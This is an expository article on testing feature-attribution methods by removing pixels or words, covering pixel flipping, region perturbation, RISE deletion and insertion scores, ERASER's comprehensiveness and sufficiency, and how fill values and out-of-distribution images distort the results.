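# Testing attribution methods by removing pixels: deletion curves, remove-and-retrain and their corrections

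## What attribution methods claim, and how removing pixels tests the claim

An attribution method scores each input feature by its importance to a model's prediction. For images, the features are pixels, and the scores for one image make up an attribution map, usually displayed as a heatmap over the photograph. A common way to check the scores is a removal test, in which an experimenter deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much worse the model performs. The result depends on the quality of the scores and on several decisions about how to run the test, and researchers have disputed since at least 2017 what a fall in performance shows.

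The models here are image classifiers, which compute a number, called a class score, for each class in a fixed list and predict the class with the highest score. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and scores 1,000 classes. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly. Attribution usually concerns a single prediction. For example, we might want to know which of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph produced its high score for "gazelle".

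### The methods

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $x_i$ for a single input value. The simplest attribution is the input gradient:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the class score (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, *SmoothGrad*, 2017). Its weakness is that it is purely local. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard component of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so the only variable in the model gets no credit for the increase.

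Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, typically a black one, to the actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. For any well-behaved network, the scores of all the inputs sum to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. Because the integral is multiplied by the pixel's distance from the reference, a pixel that is black in the photograph always scores zero with a black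 reference, even when the classifier has correctly recognised a black ball.

Guided Backprop, introduced by Springenberg and colleagues, changes how backpropagation works at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal coming back from the output wherever the ReLU's forward input was negative. Guided Backprop also blocks it wherever the backward signal itself is negative. The resulting pictures are sharper, but they no longer show the true gradient.

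*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works instead at the network's last convolutional layer. This layer holds feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly each position matches a learned pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get that map's weight, sums the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. For the widely used VGG network, the result is a 14-by-14 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph, so Grad-CAM ranks regions rather than individual pixels, as the input gradient does.

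The remaining methods average over noise. Smilkov and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to notice and found that the partial derivatives at a pixel swung sharply although the classifier's answer stayed correct. A local average, they argued, should mean more than the gradient at one exact point. With $n$ noisy copies of the image, each made by adding Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_j$ of standard deviation $\sigma$, the three variants are:

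$$\text{SmoothGrad:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_j)$$

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_j)^2$$

$$\text{VarGrad:}\quad \mathrm{Var}_j\big[M_c(x+\varepsilon_j)\big]$$

The squares and variances apply to each input value separately. Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop can replace $M_c$, which multiplies the number of methods to test. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that is the default in the public SmoothGrad code.

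SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad differ more than their formulas suggest. The mean of a set of squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so SmoothGrad-Squared is VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. If a model's class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient is the same for every image. SmoothGrad then returns the weights, SmoothGrad-Squared returns their squares, and VarGrad returns zero for every pixel, including those that matter most. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies under noise. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites an analysis by Seo and colleagues according to which VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order partial derivatives. It is not obvious why this variation should track importance, and *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) calls the method's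 behaviour "mysterious".

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing ground truth

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model used, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people. An attribution can be faithful without being plausible, as an example from Selvaraju and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. It did well on further pictures from the same search but less well (82%) on other test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Someone expecting clothing or instruments would have found those maps implausible, yet they pointed to a real fault in the classifier, which was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. After the researchers balanced the training pictures,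 accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%.

Checking a map against human annotation therefore does not directly test whether it shows what the network relied on. One such check computes how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings may contribute to a prediction too, and they show a butterfly photograph in which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. The box check cannot determine whether the method marked the leaf by mistake or the network relied on it.

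Nothing else can directly settle whether an attribution is correct either, because a trained network doesn't come with a list of the pixels it relied on. Every weight can be inspected, but the prediction depends on a great many of them acting together. Hooker and colleagues point out that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would have no need to estimate it. "Importance" can also have several correct values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as reference, Integrated Gradients gives each variable a half. With (1, 0) as reference, it gives everything to the second variable. Both answers are correct because each explains a different comparison, so a ground truth for the scores would first have to specify the comparison.

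### The removal test as five choices

Removing pixels makes it possible to test an attribution map without knowing beforehand which pixels matter. If the map is faithful, removing its highest-ranked pixels should harm the model's predictions more than removing others. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call this reasoning subtractive and counterfactual, because it judges whether something mattered by imagining the situation without it. They equate it with Mill's method of difference from the philosophy of science. They also count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating removal, so removal is used to produce attributions as well as to test them.

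A network needs a full grid of numbers as input, however, so "removing" a pixel means overwriting it with another value. The choice of replacement is one of five decisions the experimenter has to make.

1. How to rank the features. A map may hold three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour, and a ranking needs one. Whether to keep the sign or take absolute values changes the order. Smilkov and colleagues note that a white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, so a signed ranking could put the same kind of evidence at opposite ends.
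2. In what order to remove them. Most relevant first (MoRF) should make performance fall quickly if the ranking is good. Least relevant first (LeRF) should leave it intact for as long as possible. An insertion test runs the other way and adds top-ranked pixels to an empty or blurred image.
3. How many to remove. Ten per cent of a 224-by-224 image is about 5,000 pixels. Hooker and colleagues measured at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, because a single share may miss the point at which the damage begins.
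4. What to put in their place. This is the fill value. Black, the average of each colour channel, a blurred copy of the image and the output of a generative model have all served. Many papers call the fill value a "baseline", a word they also use for the reference image in Integrated Gradients.
5. Which model to score. The original model is cheap to run and is the one the map describes, but it may never have met an image with holes in it. A new model trained on damaged images has met plenty, but it is a different model.

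A toy case shows how the removal order and fill value interact. Suppose an image has four pixels, all with value 1, and the class score is $5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$, so the fourth pixel has no effect. The score starts at 9. With a fill value of 0 and the correct ranking, removing the most relevant pixels first lowers the score to 4, 1, 0 and 0, while removing the least relevant first gives 9, 8, 5 and 0. If the fill value is 1 instead, removing pixels never changes the score, so every ranking gets the same result.

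The toy model is predictable because each pixel contributes separately. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that a deep network is less predictable, and that its score for an image with pixels removed may drop "simply because the network has never seen anything like it in training". Such an image is called an out-of-distribution input, and a drop in its score doesn't necessarily mean that the missing pixels were important.

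### Control rankings

Removing almost any large set of pixels lowers performance, so a drop means little unless it is compared with the drop from a control ranking. A control ranking is an importance ranking made without reference to the model. The experimenter tests it in the same way, removing the same share of pixels, using the same fill value and choosing the model to score by the same method.

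Hooker and colleagues use two baselines that they think any attribution method should beat. One assigns importance at random. The other is the Sobel filter, a small fixed grid of integers that a program slides over the image to find edges, the places where brightness changes abruptly. An attribution method uses both the image and the model, while the Sobel filter uses only the image and the random baseline uses neither. If the method is no better than a baseline at finding pixels whose removal hurts the model's performance, its use of the model has added nothing that the test can detect. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods failed this comparison.

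Beating the random-order control shows that a ranking picks out informative pixels, but these could reflect a general property of photographs, such as edges, which may be informative to almost any classifier. Beating the edge-filter control is better evidence that the ranking depends on this particular model. This matters for Guided Backprop, because Sarpong and Commey report an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which its maps looked much the same after random values had replaced the network's weights.

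Even a well-run control does not account for the shape of the mask, the pattern of removed pixels. A random order removes pixels scattered evenly across the image, Grad-CAM removes solid patches, and the edge filter removes outlines. These differences in shape can themselves affect the score.

### Mutual information

Much of the later debate turns on how much a set of pixels reveals about the correct class. Mutual information expresses this as a number. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

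$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. One bit is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose half the images in a collection show cats and half show dogs, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether an image shows a cat. Let $X$ be whether a certain pixel is bright. The mutual information between $X$ and the label is 1 bit if the pixel is bright in every cat picture and no dog picture, because knowing $X$ is then enough to tell cats from dogs, and 0 if the pixel is bright in half of each. Now suppose it is bright in three quarters of the cat pictures and one quarter of the dog pictures. A bright pixel then makes a cat 75% likely, and a dark one makes a dog 75% likely. Either way, about 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so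 the pixel provides about 0.19 bits of information.

The amounts of information that individual pixels carry about the class cannot simply be added. If two pixels always match and either one alone determines the class, each has 1 bit of mutual information with the class, but the pair also has only 1 bit, so removing one of them loses no information about the class.

Mutual information in this sense depends on the images and their labels, not on the classifier. A pixel can carry a full bit of information about the class even if a given network ignores it, and a faithful map of that network would score the pixel at zero. Covert and colleagues derive conditions on the model and on how features are removed under which removal-based explanations do measure information. An experiment has to meet those conditions before anyone can interpret its scores that way.

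## Deletion and insertion curves: scoring the original model as pixels change

The simplest removal test leaves the classifier unchanged. The experimenter alters an image step by step, following the ranking from an attribution map, then runs the model on each altered copy and plots its output for the predicted class. Between 2015 and 2018, researchers developed this test from flipping single pixels in images of digits into the deletion and insertion scores that papers on new attribution methods still report.

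### Pixel flipping

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed pixel flipping in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They needed a way to check their new attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and shares it out backwards through the network. In its basic form, neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

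$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score. A positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score marks evidence against it.

The test images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Bach and colleagues rescaled them so that white was −1 and black was 1, and flipped a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They flipped pixels in different orders and watched the output of a network that classified 99.2% of the digits correctly. When they flipped the highest-scored pixels first, the prediction for the true digit fell quickly, and the prediction for another digit eventually overtook it. When they began with pixels scored near zero, the prediction for the true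 digit fell much more slowly.

Some of the highest-scored pixels were blank. In a handwritten 3, for instance, the white gap on the left is evidence against an 8. Flipping the top-scored blank pixels turned the 3 into an 8. A check against an outline of the digit, like the box check on photographs, would have counted those pixels as errors.

Flipping pixels works on MNIST because almost every pixel is close to black or white. Pixels in photographs have no natural opposite. Bach and colleagues, who offered the method only as "a starting point", warned that a grey box might hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

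### Region perturbation

An overlapping team, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. Their procedure, region perturbation, removes small squares instead of single pixels:

1. Divide the image into non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by the attribution map.
2. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random value drawn from a uniform distribution.
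3. Run the classifier and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
4. Move to the next square, keeping the earlier damage, and stop after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image.
5. Repeat everything ten times, because the fill is random, and average.

This is the most-relevant-first order (MoRF). If $r_k$ is the square in position $k$ of the ranking and $g$ is the operation that overwrites it, the altered images are

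$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

Samek and colleagues summarised the resulting curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the score $f$ across $L$ steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big] \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over all test images. A higher AOPC is better.

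Samek and colleagues used a random fill because they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. They regarded a region as relevant if replacing it "in arbitrary ways" lowered the score. The journal version, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned* (2017), adds that a model generating realistic patches could introduce its own biases, and that uniform noise produces out-of-distribution inputs.

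The 2015 experiments compared LRP with two older methods, sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, and with a random order. Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by the size of the input gradient across its colour channels. Deconvolution sends the output signal backwards through the network and discards negative values at each ReLU. Samek and colleagues used two existing convolutional networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs. They took 5,040 test images each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397, another set of scenes, and gave the SUN397 images to the Places network.

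LRP had the highest AOPC on all three sets, and deconvolution came second, clearly ahead of the random order. Sensitivity analysis did better than random on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, but worse than random on SUN397 with the same classifier. Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the SUN397 images being unlike the network's training images, which made its gradients less reliable.

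The attribution methods beat the random order by a much wider margin on ImageNet than on the scene collections. Samek and colleagues suggested that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so removing random squares lowers the classifier's score nearly as much as removing the highest-ranked ones. AOPC values from different datasets therefore can't be compared directly.

The order of the methods also depended on the size of the squares. In the journal version, the team repeated the test with squares of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side. They reported that LRP ranked first at every size, but deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis only with squares of 9 or 19 pixels. The team suggested that this happened because deconvolution maps resemble pictures of the network's filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Replacing a square of about that size destroys a filter's whole response, while changing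 a single pixel hardly disturbs it. If so, the comparison between the two older methods partly measured how closely the squares matched the filters in size.

### Removing the least relevant pixels first

AOPC looks only at the top of the ranking, while the least-relevant-first order (LeRF) tests the bottom. Subtracting the MoRF curve from the LeRF curve gives the area between perturbation curves (ABPC), for which *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the formula

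$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s_{\mathrm{LeRF}}(k) - s_{\mathrm{MoRF}}(k)\big]$$

where $s(k)$ is the model's score after $k$ removals. A ranking that does not separate important parts from unimportant ones gets a value near zero, because the two orders then do similar damage.

### Deletion and insertion

The terms "deletion" and "insertion", which most papers now use, come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The paper introduces an attribution method, also called RISE, that needs no access to the network's internals. It darkens parts of an image with thousands of random masks, records the class probability for each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. A pixel scores highly if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

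Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores to evaluate the maps. The deletion score starts from the full image and sets pixels to zero, from highest-ranked to lowest, a fixed number at a time, until none are left. The deletion curve plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed, and the score is the area under this curve. A small area is good, since the probability should drop sharply early on. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

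Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image but replaced deleted pixels with a constant. They explained that adding pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp outlines that can mislead the classifier. For example, an oval patch on a grey background might look like a balloon. A blurred canvas has fewer such edges. Blurring is less useful for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings, so the probability hardly changes. They also noted that starting from a blurred image raised the insertion scores of all the methods.

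The RISE paper compares its method with three others on the ImageNet validation set, using two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Of the three, only Grad-CAM uses the network's internal values. The sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time and measures the effect on the network's output. LIME alters groups of neighbouring pixels at random and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

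| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

RISE ranked first in every column of the 2018 comparison, and the other three methods kept the same order. Some gaps were small, though, such as LIME's 0.0015 lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet50 deletion. Only RISE has an error estimate, and it covers only the randomness of its masks. The comparison also had no control ranking, so it doesn't show how much better any method did than a random order.

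RISE and the deletion score both set pixels to zero and measure the resulting probability, which may have given RISE an advantage. This similarity can't fully explain RISE's results, since the sliding-window method also covers parts of the image and came last every time.

Petsiuk and colleagues thought it natural that the scores were better for ResNet50, the stronger classifier. The insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but all four methods have lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. A network whose confidence drops easily will produce low deletion scores whatever map is used, so the scores are useful for comparing methods on one network but much less useful for comparing networks.

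### A worked example

This example uses an image divided into four equal patches and two rankings of them, A and B. The table gives the probability of the predicted class as the patches are removed. The last column shows the probability when they are removed in the reverse of ranking A.

| Patches removed | A, most relevant first | B, most relevant first | A, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
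| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the deletion score, join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the four strips, each 0.25 wide. The two end points count half:

$$\text{A: } 0.25\,(0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.30$$
$$\text{B: } 0.25\,(0.45 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.05) = 0.55$$

For the AOPC, take the fall from 0.9 at each of the five points and average:

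$$\text{A: } (0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.56$$
$$\text{B: } (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8)/5 = 0.36$$

Ranking A has the smaller area under the curve and the larger area over it, so it does better on both scores. This agreement is not extra evidence for A, because the two scores always order rankings the same way on a single image when the fill is the same and all the patches are removed. Every ranking starts from the same intact image and ends with the same blank one, so only the points in between can differ, and both scores depend on the sum of those points. The scores can disagree when the experiment stops early, as the 2015 one did, because the curves' last points can then differ too, and the two scores weight them differently.

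The AOPC also depends on whether the average includes the starting point, where the fall is always zero. The 2026 KernelSHAP paper leaves it out and divides by the number of steps, which would give ranking A 0.70 instead of 0.56 on the same curve.

Insertion is closely related to the last column of the table. With a single fill value, adding A's top patch to a blank image produces the same picture as removing the other three patches from the full image. The insertion curve is therefore the LeRF curve read backwards (0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9), and its area is 0.60. Subtracting the deletion score of 0.30 leaves 0.30, the same number the ABPC formula gives, $(0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/4$. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports only MoRF and LeRF scores, on the grounds that they can be transformed into deletion and insertion scores.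 This correspondence doesn't hold for the scores Petsiuk and colleagues computed, because they replaced deleted pixels with a constant but inserted pixels into a blurred image.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency in text

The same tests exist for language. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They call such a passage a rationale. To test whether a rationale $r$ influenced a model's prediction for a text $x$, they defined two measures, where $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the class $j$ it originally predicted:

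$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the experimenter removes the rationale, and corresponds to deletion. Sufficiency is the fall when the experimenter keeps only the rationale, and corresponds to insertion. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a film review is positive. The probability falls to 30% without the words "a superb cast" and to 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.05. A good rationale scores high on comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low on sufficiency.

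Many attribution methods score every word instead of picking out a passage, so the experimenter has to choose how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues first set the number to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They then borrowed from Samek and colleagues to define a version that averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, and kept their name for it, AOPC.

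They ranked words by simple gradients, by LIME, at random, and by attention, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. For a movie-review classifier built on the language model BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for the random order. Removing the words LIME ranked highest therefore did the most damage, but attention agreed best with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME on a scale where 1 is perfect.

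Sufficiency did not always distinguish a method from chance. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, attention scored 0.583, worse than the random order's 0.487. The scores are even less informative when the model is weak. On a dataset of clinical-trial articles, where the classifier performed poorly, comprehensiveness ranged only from −0.002 to 0.046. All the sufficiency scores, including the random order's, were negative, meaning the model became more confident after losing most of the article.

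### Why the scores became standard

Deletion and insertion curves need only a trained model and some images, without any retraining. Removing 500 pixels at a time from a 224-by-224 photograph takes about 100 runs of the classifier. The 2015 design needs more computation because it uses ten random fills for each of 100 steps, but Samek and colleagues ran it on one workstation in about 36 hours for two configurations of 5,040 images each. DeYoung and colleagues likewise mention that their measures need less computation than ones that test each word separately.

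The curves also need no human labels. The experimenter can track the model's score for its predicted class, whether or not the prediction is correct, and nobody has to draw boxes around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues considered this fairer as well as less work, because a deletion curve, unlike a comparison with hand-drawn boxes, can score a map higher for marking the road beneath a car when the model relies on the road.

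Because of these advantages, researchers still use the scores on types of model that barely existed in 2015. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) call deletion and insertion "widely used" and use them to compare their method, AHA, with eight others. They test a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and average the scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. The fast version of AHA has the best deletion score, 0.138 against 0.142 for its closest rival, TIS, but TIS has the better insertion score, 0.638 against 0.611. After three further optimisation steps on each image, AHA leads on both, with 0.122 for deletion and 0.649 for insertion. The paper also reports insertion minus deletion as a measure of faithfulness. Because both scores use the same fills, this is essentially the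 area between the MoRF and LeRF curves.

AHA learns by optimising approximations of these two scores, so its lead on them is weaker evidence than a lead on an unrelated test. Schinagl and colleagues themselves describe the scores as proxies that are sensitive to the choice of fill.

Researchers have also applied these tests to segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel instead of to the whole image. The 2026 KernelSHAP paper applies MoRF, LeRF, AOPC and ABPC to three-dimensional medical scans, and adds normalised versions because the range of scores varies from scan to scan. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, replace the top 20% of pixels inside a target region with the mean colour and divide the fall in confidence by the original confidence. They also run an insertion test. A method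 that masks squares of the image and measures the effect came first on deletion, but a relative of Grad-CAM came first on insertion. Because insertion tended to favour broader maps, Sakib and colleagues rank methods by deletion and keep insertion as a secondary diagnostic.

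## When the drop comes from the damage and not from the lost information

A deletion curve can fall because the removed pixels held evidence for the class, or because the altered image has become so unlike the training photographs that the network's output is close to arbitrary. Only the first effect supports the attribution map, but the curve shows the sum of the two.

Comparing the map with a control ranking cancels out the damage only if every mask causes the same amount of it. Suppose removing the top pixels of a good map lowers the class probability by 0.6, with 0.5 from lost evidence and 0.1 from damage. Removing pixels in random order might lower it by only 0.1 through lost evidence, but by another 0.5 through damage, because it leaves thousands of isolated black dots. The two rankings then get the same score, although only the map found the evidence. A test that scores only the original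 network measures both effects together. Hooker and colleagues try to separate them by comparing accuracy with and without retraining.

### Removing evidence also adds some

Two papers described the problem in 2017, a year before RISE introduced its deletion and insertion scores. Both produced attribution maps by searching for a mask that changes the classifier's output, and both found masks that changed it by damaging the image rather than by removing information the classifier used.

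Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two regions that a map might show. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In their photograph of seals, the sufficient region was tiny and showed a single seal, with parts of a whiskered face, yet the classifier recognized it with over 90% confidence. The destroying region was much larger. Insertion tests for something like the sufficient region, and deletion tests for something like the destroying region.

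Finding either region means removing part of the image, and Dabkowski and Gal pointed out that every way of removing it introduces new evidence. A green patch may count as evidence for grass, which raises the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Softmax probabilities add up to one, so a higher score for "giraffe" lowers the probability of the true class even if all the evidence for it is still there.

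The mask can also do damage without hiding anything. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently recognised as a tabby cat, and a mask that darkens its pixels by amounts almost too small to see. After they applied the mask, the classifier no longer recognised the cat. To make such masks harder to find, they blended the image $X$ with an alternative image $A$ instead of with black:

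$$E = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

Here $M$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If $A$ is a blurred copy of $X$, the mask can't easily create sharp artefacts, but blurring leaves most of the evidence in smooth scenes such as seashores and mountains. Their own method trains a network to produce masks. During training they chose a new $A$ each time, using a strong blur in half the cases and a random colour with added noise in the rest, so that the network could not adapt to a single fill.

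They also proposed a score that needs no fill at all. The experimenter crops the image to the tightest rectangle around the highlighted region and runs the classifier on the crop:

$$s(a,p) = \log\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability of the class. Lower is better. A crop covering a quarter of the image that keeps a probability of 0.9 scores about −1.28, against 0.11 for the whole image at the same probability. Cropping leaves no holes. However, the experimenter has to stretch the crop to the size the network accepts, which is itself a change to the image, and a single rectangle says little about the ranking of the pixels inside it.

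Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest mask that makes the class probability collapse. Without constraints, the search produced masks that exploited quirks of the network. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, with a constant fill, drew sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi argued that such images almost never occur in normal use, so they are a poor guide to the network's normal behaviour. Constant and noise fills were more likely than blur to produce such masks because they allow sharp colour contrasts.

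Fong and Vedaldi made their masks coarse and smooth and shifted them slightly at random during the search. They then tested simplified versions of the masks on 5,000 ImageNet images with constant, noise and blur fills. The class probability fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. The same check is useful for removal tests, because a drop that appears with several unrelated fills is less likely to come from the artefacts of one of them.

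Ordinary attribution maps are less affected by these quirks because no search has tuned them to lower the output. The method of Schinagl and colleagues is closer to the 2017 searches because it optimises directly for a lower output. But even a plain rectangle can have an unexpected effect. When Fong and Vedaldi obscured a box around a truck's back bumper, which another attribution method had highlighted, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

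### Why deletion and insertion start at opposite ends

Deletion starts from the photograph, and each step makes the image less like the network's training images. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred canvas, which is usually the image in the series least like them. Both curves are therefore most trustworthy where the image is closest to the original photograph, which is the left end for deletion and the right end for insertion.

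These images also contribute different shares of the area under each curve. For ranking A in the four-patch example of the previous section, images with at least half their patches blank supply 29% of the area under the deletion curve and 48% of the area under the insertion curve. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early, so the emptier images add little to its area, but it makes the insertion curve rise while most of the image is still blank, so they add more there.

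### The fill value can decide the winner

The choice of fill matters even for a model so simple that no input is out of distribution. For example, $f = 3a + b$ outputs 1.3 when $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 1.0, so the best ranking with this fill puts $b$ first.

Now suppose the experimenter uses the dataset averages as fill values, −0.5 for $a$ and 0.9 for $b$. Replacing $a$ lowers the output by $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, and replacing $b$ lowers it by 0.1. The best ranking now puts $a$ first.

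| Fill | Order | Output before removal | After one removal | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $a$ first | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Zero | $b$ first | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | $a$ first | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Average | $b$ first | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

The input gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so it ranks $a$ first. Gradient times input is 0.3 for $a$ and 1.0 for $b$, so it ranks $b$ first. An experimenter who fills with zero would conclude that gradient times input is the better method, while one who fills with the averages would conclude that the input gradient is better, even though both measured the outputs correctly.

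For any linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing input $x_i$ by a fill value $r_i$ changes the output by

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced}) = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

This is also the Integrated Gradients score when $r$ is the reference image. If the test uses the same reference, Integrated Gradients therefore gives, by construction, the best possible ranking for a linear model. Fong and Vedaldi also noted that the plain gradient of a linear classifier can't show which parts of a particular image mattered, whereas modelling deletion as multiplication by a mask leads to gradient times input.

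The formula also shows that a test with a black fill can't detect the importance of black pixels, and neither can Integrated Gradients with a black reference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates the difficulty of choosing a neutral value with a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. If zero marks a missing measurement, a model that has learned the danger of low blood sugar would treat that value as dangerous rather than neutral, because a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal.

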